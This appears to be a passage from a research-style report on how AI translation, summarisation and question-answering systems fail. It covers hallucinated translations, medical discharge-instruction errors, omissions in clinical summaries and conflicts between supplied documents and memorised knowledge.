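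General language models fail in further ways because they translate by following an instruction and may not carry it out. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In detachment from the instruction, the model leaves the text untranslated or writes in the wrong language. In detachment from the source, it repeats itself or adds information. One model translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into a natural Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box *on Tmall*, a Chinese shopping site. Perhaps the model had seen many Chinese texts in which people bought gadgets there.

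A more accurate model would have left Tmall out. With this model, a reader would have benefited from a warning that nothing in the English supported those words. Some researchers try to provide such warnings by estimating the source contribution, which is how much the source text shaped the output.

### How often language models hallucinate

Wu and colleagues found the Tmall sentence while building HalloMTBench, a collection of translation hallucinations by language models. They drew 4.07 million English texts, 370,000 for each of 11 target languages, from the materials of a 2024 translation competition and a large web collection. Four commercial models (Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) translated every text.

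Three more language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as judges. If at least two of them labelled a translation a hallucination, five professional linguists checked and classified it. Lead annotators reviewed a tenth of each linguist's daily work. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations.

4,070,000 texts × 4 models = 16,280,000 translations

16,280,000 ÷ 5,435 ≈ 3,000

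One confirmed case in 3,000 translations is a rough estimate of how often these models hallucinated, and probably too low, since the linguists saw only what the judges had flagged. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists in 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of hallucination. But they measured this on the 5,435 confirmed cases, all of which the judges had already flagged, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations the judges missed.

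The hallucination rate also varied widely between languages. The models produced about 1.48 million translations into each language, and the linguists confirmed 1,025 hallucinations in Portuguese (about 1 in 1,400) but only 51 in Chinese (about 1 in 29,000). The rate was highest, at about 0.24% or 1 in 400, for texts of under 50 characters, lowest for those of 100 to 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. All 11 languages have plenty of text for training, so we can infer little from these figures about languages with less, such as Somali or Armenian.

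Readers would notice many of these failures. In about two-thirds of the cases from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the output was in the wrong language. The models often confused similar languages, giving Chinese for Japanese or Spanish for Portuguese. But 69% of Qwen3-Max's cases were additions like the one about Tmall, which a reader has little chance of noticing.

Hallucination rates on the finished benchmark are much higher. Wu and colleagues had 17 models translate the texts behind the 5,435 cases and found rates from 33% for GPT-4o-mini to 84% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a much smaller model. Every text in the collection had already led at least one of the four original models to hallucinate, so the rates are higher than would be expected in ordinary use. The ranking may also be biased, because all three judges were among the 17 models and may have been lenient towards their own output. Two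 of them came second and third.

Older benchmarks now show almost no hallucinations because researchers built several of them from the failures of earlier, dedicated translation systems, and newer models rarely fail on the same sentences. A model that scores near zero lacks those systems' weaknesses but may have others. HalloMTBench will become outdated in the same way, and developers had already replaced the models used to build it by the end of 2026.

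Developers can make hallucinations rarer without explaining them or making the system less opaque. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, a paper from Apple, describes further training on examples chosen to discourage hallucination. The training cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average across five language pairs, and by 89% across three target languages it had not covered. A 96% reduction would take a system from one hallucination in 3,000 translations to one in 75,000.

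### Small additions that look right

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, give an example from Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. An English sentence called "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" a grave threat to peace, and the Dutch translation named the country as North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, but the English sentence did not name it, and Vasileva and Sim point out that the addition could be politically insensitive.

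Automatic checks often miss additions like this. The company uses quality estimation, which scores a translation without comparing it to a human reference. It sometimes rated a translation "good" when the correct label was only "adequate", partly because it had missed added words. A couple of fluent words on the right topic hardly change how similar a translation is to its source. Vasileva and Sim also tried matching each word of the translation to a word in the source and flagging those without a match. To limit false alarms, they flagged only runs of at least two or three unmatched words, so the method cannot catch a single added word, such as a "not" in a set of medical instructions.

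Some additions are improvements. A human translator may spell out an acronym or add a few words that foreign readers need, and Vasileva and Sim found language models doing the same. An editor who sees "North Korea" added in the Dutch has to decide whether to keep it. An explanation, unlike greater accuracy, could show whether the model took the name from an earlier paragraph of the same document or from its memorised knowledge, which would help the editor even if the name is correct.

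To build better detectors, developers need examples with the exact words at fault marked. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs, in which professional translators annotated specific stretches of text. Each pair has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into training, development and test sets, so developers can use HAT to build and compare detectors. The researchers tested automatic translation metrics and large language models on it as baselines. A detector trained on such data could highlight "North Korea" for the editor, but it would not show where the model got the name.

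### Discharge instructions from Google Translate

Some of the best evidence on machine translation in use comes from hospitals, which give patients written instructions when they go home. The studies below rate how much harm an error could do, but they did not track what happened to patients afterwards.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department instructions, containing 647 sentences. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Clinicians judged that 15 of the Spanish translations (2%) and 50 of the Chinese ones (8%) could cause significant harm. In Chinese, that is an average of one such sentence for every two sets of instructions. Among Chinese sentences about medication, the rate of potentially harmful translations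 was 16%.

One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it. In the Spanish translation this became an instruction to keep the medicine, and in the Chinese an instruction to keep taking it. Nobody would have needed an explanation of a correct translation, but with a note that the system had interpreted "hold" as "keep", a doctor who could read neither language could have written "stop taking" instead.

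Other errors began with the doctor's own mistakes. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and the translations described a patch or spot on the patient's back. Sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had about 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages. A modern language model might correct "stain" to "strain". That would usually help, but unless the system reported the change, the doctor would not know that it had altered a diagnosis.

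Taira and colleagues tested more languages by asking 20 bilingual volunteers to judge 20 common instructions translated into their own languages. The translations kept the overall meaning in 82.5% of the 400 judgements. The figure was 94% for Spanish but only 55% for Armenian, in which "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile", an error no patient would act on. The Chinese version of a warning about Coumadin, a blood thinner, was more dangerous. It said that the patient's soybean level was too high and that they should stop taking soybean. A patient could easily believe this, give up soya and go on taking the drug.

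### Discharge instructions from newer systems

Studies of newer systems find good results for some languages and poor ones for others. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. According to *Beyond translation*, the figures for Russian were about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and about 80% for Google Translate. At most 6% of the instruction sets contained an error that might harm a patient.

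In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison by including professional translations. They divided 34 real sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital into 148 sections. Other professional translators scored the AI and professional versions without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of sections with an error that could affect care.

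| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Professional translators also made serious errors, in as many as one Chinese section in five, so machine translation should not be expected to be perfect. In Spanish, serious errors appeared equally often in machine and professional translations when counted by section. Among complete sets of instructions, 8 of the 34 machine translations had a serious error, compared with 4 of the professional ones, but the sample is too small for this difference to be conclusive.

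The hospital had chosen a dedicated translation system over a large language model because its language team preferred the dedicated system after a small trial and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would hallucinate. The Somali translations were still unsafe, with a serious error in 92% of sections. Explaining each error would not have made them safe. When errors are that common, the hospital needs to know the error rate and use a human translator.

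Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested machine translations edited by professional linguists. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 texts into six languages from 1 to 5. In Armenian, ChatGPT-4o's translations scored 2.4 for overall quality before editing and 3.9 after, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. Across the six languages, edited translations took an average of 7.1 minutes to produce, compared with 16.8 minutes for professional ones, and raters chose them most often. Editing saved little time in Armenian, where the linguists had more to correct, and the edited Somali translations still scored below the professional ones for completeness and fluency.

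The linguists could check ChatGPT-4o's translations without knowing how it worked, because they could read both the source and the translation. US rules already require a qualified translator to check machine translations when accuracy is essential. If a hospital can find a qualified translator and follows these rules, it gets most of the protection that an explanation of the system might give.

A more recent trial had a favourable result for one tool but was too small to settle much. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had three tools translate four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Medical translators found five potentially harmful errors from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate combined, and none from ChatGPT-4. But with only 12 ChatGPT-4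 translations, the upper limit on its failure rate is 22%, so the trial cannot rule out a harmful error in one set of instructions in five. The researchers also used the versions available in September 2024, which developers had long since replaced.

### When the alternative is no translation

Comparing machine translation with professional translators can make it look worse than it is in practice, because many patients get no professional help. Li, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments*, pooled 28 studies from English-speaking emergency departments. Staff used a professional interpreter in 29% of the encounters that needed one, and in only 16% of those with adults. The studies varied widely and dealt with spoken interpreting, but written help is also scarce. According to *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department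 Discharge Instructions*, most patients who prefer a language other than English receive their instructions in English.

Khoong described one such patient to Laura Kurtzman of the University of California, San Francisco. The man had left an emergency department with a neck injury and a protective collar, not knowing that he had to wear it. He came back carrying the collar and his English instructions, and asked what they said. Even a translation with several errors would probably have told him to put the collar on. Khoong thinks Google Translate is "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". She and her colleagues suggest also giving patients the English text, so that a relative who reads English can compare the two. They also suggest having an interpreter go through the doctor's instructions while the patient reads the translation.

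Hospitals also have practical reasons to try machine translation. St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in a year and was looking for a technological solution in July 2026 (Carlow Nationalist, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, 2026). Emerson's *Lost in translation* (Irish Times, 2026) presents AI translation in healthcare as a good news story and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places.

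That argument is plausible for conversation, since an emergency department is noisy, hurried and full of technical terms. It is weaker for written text, because a patient who reads about their soybean level at home that evening has nobody to ask. In conversation, a patient who hears something odd from a translation app can ask the doctor to repeat it, and the doctor may notice an answer that makes no sense.

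Clinicians without an approved translation tool often use a public one. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* describes such tools as "not auditable", so a hospital may have no record to examine if a patient comes to harm. The hospital could instead run its own model and keep each original, its translation and the model's version number. Those records would help trace an error to a particular version, though nobody could say why that version made it.

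### A greeting that led to an arrest

In October 2017 a Palestinian man who worked on a West Bank building site posted a picture on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer. His Arabic caption meant, roughly, "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours before they discovered the mistake and let him go. Facebook apologised. An interpreter who blogs as rpstranslations (2026) gives this account in *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* and adds that, according to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest.

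People who cannot read the original often judge a translation by whether it fits the situation. In this case, that test probably made the error more convincing. Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photograph of a bulldozer seemed to confirm the threat, although it looked threatening only because of the translation.

An accurate translation would have prevented the arrest, and so would an officer who could read Arabic. Many kinds of explanation would have been useless. For example, a heat map highlighting the Arabic words that led to "attack them" would not have helped someone who couldn't read those words. If the system had assigned a harmless alternative almost as high a probability, a warning saying so might have made the police hesitate. But a system can also assign a high probability to a wrong translation.

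An explanation would have been more useful to Facebook afterwards. Its engineers could not have found out whether the fault lay in the spelling, the dialect or the training data, or which other greetings it affected, just by correcting this one caption or improving overall accuracy. They could have learned a good deal by translating many similar captions, without examining the model's internals.

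### Choosing a gender the source does not give

English uses "doctor" for men and women, but a Spanish translation normally has to choose between *el doctor* and *la doctora*. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019), Stanovsky and colleagues tested six translation systems on sentences such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", in which "her" refers to the doctor. Across eight target languages, the systems tended to translate a person's gender more accurately when it matched the stereotype for the job, and they often made the doctor a man despite the pronoun.

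The researchers then added a stereotyped adjective, so that "the doctor" became "the pretty doctor". One system's accuracy improved in the languages they tried, even though the pronoun had already settled the doctor's gender. The result suggests that the system relied on associations between words when it should have used the grammar. The researchers obtained this partial explanation just by changing the input. Developers have long since replaced the 2019 systems, so the study's error rates do not describe current ones. HalloMTBench would not detect the problem, because none of its four categories covers a wrong gender.

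Greater accuracy would solve the problem when the source gives the person's gender, as it does here, but not when the source leaves it open. The Turkish pronoun *o* means both "he" and "she", so a test could not count "He is a doctor" as a mistranslation of "O bir doktor". The English reader still comes to believe that the doctor is a man, which the Turkish writer did not say. To avoid this, the reader needs to know that the system chose the gender, but not how it chose.

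In 2018 Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation of some short Turkish sentences. This is harder for a long document. If a Turkish medical history mentions ten people and never gives their gender, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of "he" and "she". A careful human translator would ask the author, or add a note that the original does not specify gender.

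## What goes wrong in summarisation when the choice of content is hidden?

Leaving out a sentence is a mistake in a translation, but a summary has to leave out most of the original, which means deciding what matters. A reader who sees only the summary cannot see that decision. A doctor who reads a summary of a patient's record, for example, does not know which test results are missing. Someone who reads the AI summary above a page of search results, or an asylum caseworker in Britain who reads a summary of an interview, also cannot tell what was left out.

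With an older extractive summariser, an engineer could look up the score of a missing sentence and find, for example, that the sentence ranked low because it came near the end of the document. A neural summariser need not compute such a score, so even its developers cannot look up why a fact is missing.

### One trial report, three faulty summaries

Suppose a summariser receives this invented text:

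> For 12 weeks, 240 adults with mild asthma used either a new inhaler or their usual one. Those with the new inhaler had fewer attacks. Two people with heart disease fainted after using it, and the researchers advised such patients to avoid it.

Its summary could fail in three ways.

| Failure | Summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statement | In a 12-week trial, adults with a new inhaler had fewer asthma attacks and lower costs. | The text does not mention costs |
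| Distortion | A new inhaler prevents asthma attacks. | The text reports fewer attacks among 240 adults with mild asthma over 12 weeks |
| Omission | In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with mild asthma, those with a new inhaler had fewer attacks than those with their usual one. | The warning about heart disease is missing |

All three summaries lack the warning, but in the last one that is the only fault, and every word of it is supported.

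A reader who has the original can search it for "costs" and find nothing. A distortion is harder to catch because it starts from a real sentence, so the reader has to compare the wording. An omission leaves no phrase to look up, so the reader would have to read the whole source and decide what belonged in the summary, which is the work the summary was meant to save. A patient with heart disease who reads the last summary has no reason to suspect anything is wrong.

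### Statements the source does not support

Early neural summarisers often made things up. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google had people mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the neural systems' summaries contained at least one. Most of the hallucinations added something that was not in the article, and over 90% of these additions were false. The systems learned this partly from their training data, which used the BBC's own opening sentences as model summaries. Those sentences went beyond the rest of the article about as often as the systems' summaries did, because journalists put facts there that they do not repeat.

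Leading models now hallucinate and distort content much less. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested a related task, answering questions about the evidence in cancer research papers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each, but the researchers recorded 67 omissions for GPT-5 and 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro when they compared the models' answers with experts' answers.

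Some unsupported statements are harder to deal with because they are sensible guesses. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examined summaries of 31 calls about people having heart attacks. In one call, a doctor mentioned that a patient was confused and had a history of cirrhosis, a liver disease. The summary included a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure, which nobody on the call had mentioned. The diagnosis may have been right, but the receiving team would treat a colleague's diagnosis differently from a program's inference, and they could not tell from the summary which this was.

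### Claims broader than the source

The same study found a more dangerous kind of error. Several times, when a doctor said that a drug was ready or under consideration, the summary recorded it as given. The drug's name was correct, so a quick comparison with the call might not have revealed the mistake.

Research papers are especially easy to distort because so much depends on their qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

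- a result about the people studied becomes a statement about a whole class of people
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense fact
- a description becomes advice

One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group but omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

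Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

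Some of these changes are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee counted it as a broadening when "did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats became "does not significantly increase" them. They did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Their figures therefore measure how often the wording departed from the source, and only some of those departures would mislead a doctor. Developers have since replaced all the models in the study.

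Across the models tested with both requests, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would contain a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate about the reason. They compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, and suggest more generally that training may have rewarded confident answers over cautious ones. A user who adds "be accurate" would reasonably expect a more careful summary, and only a large comparison showed that several models produced the opposite.

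### Omissions in medical notes

Some of the most detailed counts of omissions come from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of doctors' consultations. Two doctors checked each note sentence against the transcript and each transcript sentence against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

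| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

The two percentages have different denominators, since a transcript is much longer than a note, so the averages per note are easier to compare. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because 44% of them were major, against 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

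The researchers, who all worked for the medical AI company Tortus AI, reduced both kinds of error by rewriting the instructions. One version produced no major omissions in 25 notes. By the calculation used earlier for translations, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes. They also refined the instructions on the same transcripts they used for scoring, so the result might not hold for other consultations.

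More recent studies also find more omissions than hallucinations, though their counts differ. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports omissions in 18% of 356 AI-drafted visit notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. Potentially serious cases of both were rare, at about 2% of notes. *OmitEHR* (2026) found far more omissions in summaries of hospital stays. Its detector learns which sentences of a record clinicians included in their own summaries before language models were common, then lists similar sentences that are missing from an AI summary. Clinicians who checked these lists for 25 admissions confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary.

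A hospital stay generates a longer record than a single visit, so its summary can omit more. But the number of omissions found also depends on how people look for them. When a language model proposed candidate omissions for the same 25 admissions, clinicians confirmed an average of only 3.3. Even 5.6 may be too low, because a detector trained on clinicians' past choices will tend to miss whatever they habitually left out.

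Language models are poor at finding omissions even when they have the original. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites the AbsenceBench test, in which models received an original document and an edited copy. They found most of the inserted text, but their scores were on average 57% lower for deleted text. People may not share this weakness, since physicians in another study the paper cites caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual mistakes.

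### What an explanation of an omission would have to contain

A statement in a summary can be explained by pointing to the passage behind it, but explaining an omission requires comparing it with what was included. For the inhaler, the explanation would have to cover why the summary included the number of participants but not the fainting, and what change, such as more space, would have led to the warning being included. The effect of more space can be tested, because if the warning is still missing from a summary twice as long, lack of space was not the reason.

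*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) inferred what 13 models treat as important by requesting summaries of different lengths and checking which questions about the source each summary could answer. If even the shortest summary answers a question, the model ranks that information highly. The rankings were consistent and broadly similar across models, but matched human judgements only weakly. Asking the models directly what was important did not recover these rankings. A chatbot's answer about what matters in a document therefore may not predict what it will include in a summary.

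*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) detects omissions by changing the source. Suppose we replace "fainted" in the trial report with "slept badly" and recompute the probability the model assigns to the original summary. That probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions fainting, because the new source contradicts it, and hardly change if the summary leaves fainting out. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with a given fact and one without, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 for four open-weight models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method can show that a summary does not depend on a fact, but not why. It also requires someone to name the fact first, which a reader who has never seen the source cannot do.

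Sometimes a model omits content because of something outside the source. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that keep notes about their users. When the notes described someone as anxious and fond of brief answers, and that person asked for a simple reply, the models could drop information that mattered to the decision without saying so. When told never to do this, they mostly added a disclaimer. Having the model first list the essential points, without seeing those notes, worked better. Yet when Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the facts from a transcript before writing a note based on it, major omissions in 25 notes rose from 24 to 47. The tasks and models differ, but nobody could have predicted from either system's design that a similar step would help in one and harm in the other.

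### Where a fact stands in the document

A fact's place in the source may affect whether it appears in the summary. News stories usually put the main facts first, and older summarisers learned to rely on this. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) quotes researchers who wondered whether such models "identify important content or just find the start of the document". *ThreadSumm* (2026) points out that if a model favours the start when it summarises a debate, the side that comes first gets more than its share of the summary.

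With long inputs, language models have also tended to overlook material in the middle. The usual test hides one relevant document among many others and asks a question about it. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tries five positions among 20 documents. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the effect almost disappears in some practical uses. The question in these tests tells the model what to look for, but a summariser has to pick out the important fact without that help.

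The evidence on summaries themselves is mixed. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models summarise sets of news articles presented in different orders, and found that the order hardly mattered, with scores typically differing by less than 0.02. But the score measured how many words a summary shared with a human-written one, so it would hardly change if a long summary lost a short warning.

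*A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) measured positional bias more directly by checking how many of the facts in human-written summaries also appeared in the model's, depending on where each video came in the input. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading model in early 2026, scored lower in some settings, but its summaries were often shorter and more abstract, so a low score could mean either sensible condensing or the loss of something important. For a single document, a user who suspects that position matters can move the passage to the front and request several new summaries. If the warning now appears in most of them and did not before, its position was probably part of the reason it was left out.

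Selective summaries can influence what people do. Computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego found that language models changed the framing or sentiment of the source in 26% of summaries, according to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*. They then showed 70 people either product reviews or AI summaries of them, and those who read the summaries were far more likely to want the product. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports one proposed reason, that models concentrate on the beginning of a text. If a review opened with praise and ended by mentioning a broken hinge, the summary would then omit the hinge. The researchers had picked extreme cases, such as summaries that made negative reviews positive, so the effect of a typical summary is probably smaller.

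### A summary that left out the collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied the errors in AI summaries and their effect on people who had seen the original event. They used two animated films, each about 25 seconds long, in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The junction has a stop sign in one film and a yield sign in the other.

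ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both films five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the central details. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) adds that the researchers had requested at least 300 words, so lack of space cannot explain the omissions.

The models may never have detected the collision. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model was shown a car driving into the side of a tram and reported a "near-collision". The summary looks the same whether a model missed an event or detected it and left it out, but the remedies differ. Better instructions might help with a poor choice of content, but not with an event the model failed to recognise. Asking the model directly whether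 the car hit anyone would give some indication of whether it had detected the collision. Because the models may have missed the collision, the figure of 19 out of 20 cannot be applied to summaries of written documents, where the collision would be described in the text. The sample is also small, with two films and one set of instructions.

In the second part of the study, 328 adults watched one of the films. One or two days later they read a summary of it and took a memory test. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign, an error the researchers had inserted rather than one the models had made. Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. With two answers to choose from, guessing would have given 50%, so some of the second group had apparently replaced what they saw with what they read. Neuroscience News'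 *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether people believed an AI or a human had written the summary.

Organisations often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. A police officer who checks an AI-drafted report might do so from memory, but this experiment suggests that reading the report can change that memory. It would be safer for the officer to check the report against the recording, or to write down what happened before reading it. The effect was less clear in an earlier experiment described in PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. Conversations with a misleading chatbot clearly increased false memories, but misleading summaries produced only slightly more than accurate material did, a difference that could have been chance.

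### People also select and distort

Human authors leave things out of summaries too, and nobody can see how they choose either. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, and found that these notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than GPT-4's. In the study of cancer papers, the models' answers included many supported facts that were missing from the experts' answers. What counts as an omission depends on what someone thinks belongs in the summary, and doctors who rated the summaries of transfer calls often praised them for leaving out irrelevant talk.

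Direct comparisons of quality favour models in some studies and experts in others. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a study in which summaries by language models were as good as medical experts' in 45% of cases and better in 36%. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes for colleagues taking over a patient scored higher than a model's. On a scale of 1 to 5, the physicians led by only 0.16 for completeness but by 0.52 for curation, roughly how well the author selected the content. Peters and Chin-Yee found a larger gap when they compared summaries of 100 medical articles by several GPT models and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models. University press offices, which have reasons to exaggerate,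 might have done worse than the experts.

These comparisons rule out any general claim that people summarise better, but hidden choices made by people and by models still differ. A colleague can ask the doctor who wrote a note whether the patient mentioned chest pain, and the doctor, who was there, may remember, if imperfectly. Human authors are also less likely to all make the same error. When ten doctors summarise similar cases, one may include a fact that another tends to drop. A hospital that uses one model for every summary could lose the same kind of fact each time, and since different models rank information in similar ways, a second model might well leave it out too.

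## What goes wrong in question answering when the basis of an answer is hidden?

A reader who doubts a summary can check the original document, but someone who doubts an answer may have no source to check. If they asked a chatbot what a passport costs, the answer would look the same whether the figure came from a web page the software had just fetched, a file they had supplied, or memorised knowledge.

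An answer's origin matters because memorised knowledge and supplied text fail in different ways. Memorised knowledge starts to go out of date when training ends, and is patchy on anything that few texts mention. Supplied text can be newer, but it may be wrong, or someone may have planted it. A user who knew that a price came from memorised knowledge would check whether it had changed, but if they knew it came from a web page, they would check who runs the site.

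### An old fee and a new leaflet

Suppose a passport cost €80 for ten years, and thousands of pages in a model's training data give that price. In March the fee rises to €95. An applicant pastes the passport office's new 30-page leaflet into a chatbot and asks what a passport costs. (The fees and the scores below are invented.)

Without the leaflet, the model might compute a score of 4.0 for "80" and 1.0 for "95". If these were the only options, the formula used for "bank" and "bench" would give them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. With the leaflet, the score for "95" rises to 4.5 while "80" stays at 4.0, so the new fee has a probability of 0.62 and the old one 0.38. If the software picks an answer at random using these probabilities, about 38 of every 100 applicants who paste in the same leaflet will read that a passport costs €80.

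Each score combines the influence of the training data with that of the leaflet, so an engineer who can read the 0.62 still cannot tell how much the leaflet contributed. The engineer could test whether the answer depends on the leaflet by editing the leaflet to say €110 and asking again. If the answer changes to €110, it does. A citation would not show this, because a model can attach one to an answer it would have given anyway.

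The chatbot should not always follow the leaflet. If the applicant had found a leaflet from 2009 that gave a fee of €60, the memorised €80 would be the better answer. Ideally the chatbot would point out the conflict and let the applicant find out which figure is current.

### Whether the document or the memorised fact wins

Researchers call a clash between supplied text and a model's memorised knowledge a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also lists conflicts between supplied passages and conflicts within memorised knowledge, where a model gives different answers to the same question when it is reworded.

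Experiments on whether models follow a supplied text or their memory have had very different results, which *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the answer in a passage with another name, and models kept to the memorised answer 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. Quantity matters too, since Chen and colleagues found that models that received 50 to 100 passages gave the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. On this account, a model is more likely to give the old fee from memory when a leaflet mentions the new one once in a table than when it explains the increase.

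The task also makes a difference. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that called only for the supplied text with tasks that called only for memorised knowledge. Models were less accurate on both when the text contradicted what they had memorised. They still drew on memorised knowledge when they should have used the text alone, and the text misled them when they should have ignored it. They relied more on memorised knowledge when the passage was less plausible. In a similar test reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced, correctly answered 89.2% of questions that called for memorised knowledge, but 33.7% when the input included a plausible passage that contradicted the right answer.

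So users have no general rule for inferring the origin of an answer. Researchers who look inside the model have not found a simple one either. Yu and colleagues identified some attention heads (the units that carry out attention in parallel) that favour the supplied text and others that favour memorised knowledge. In 2025, *Memory vs. Context?* by Li and colleagues reported that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

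Chatbots also give outdated answers in ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main falsehoods about sensitive civic topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. An old figure for asylum support could mislead someone about what they are entitled to. They could not tell from the wording whether the model had relied on memorised knowledge or found an old web page, and a developer would fix these two faults differently.

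### One added sentence about a quarterback

Even when a system takes its answer from the supplied text, it may rely on a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. The best-known demonstration is Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017).

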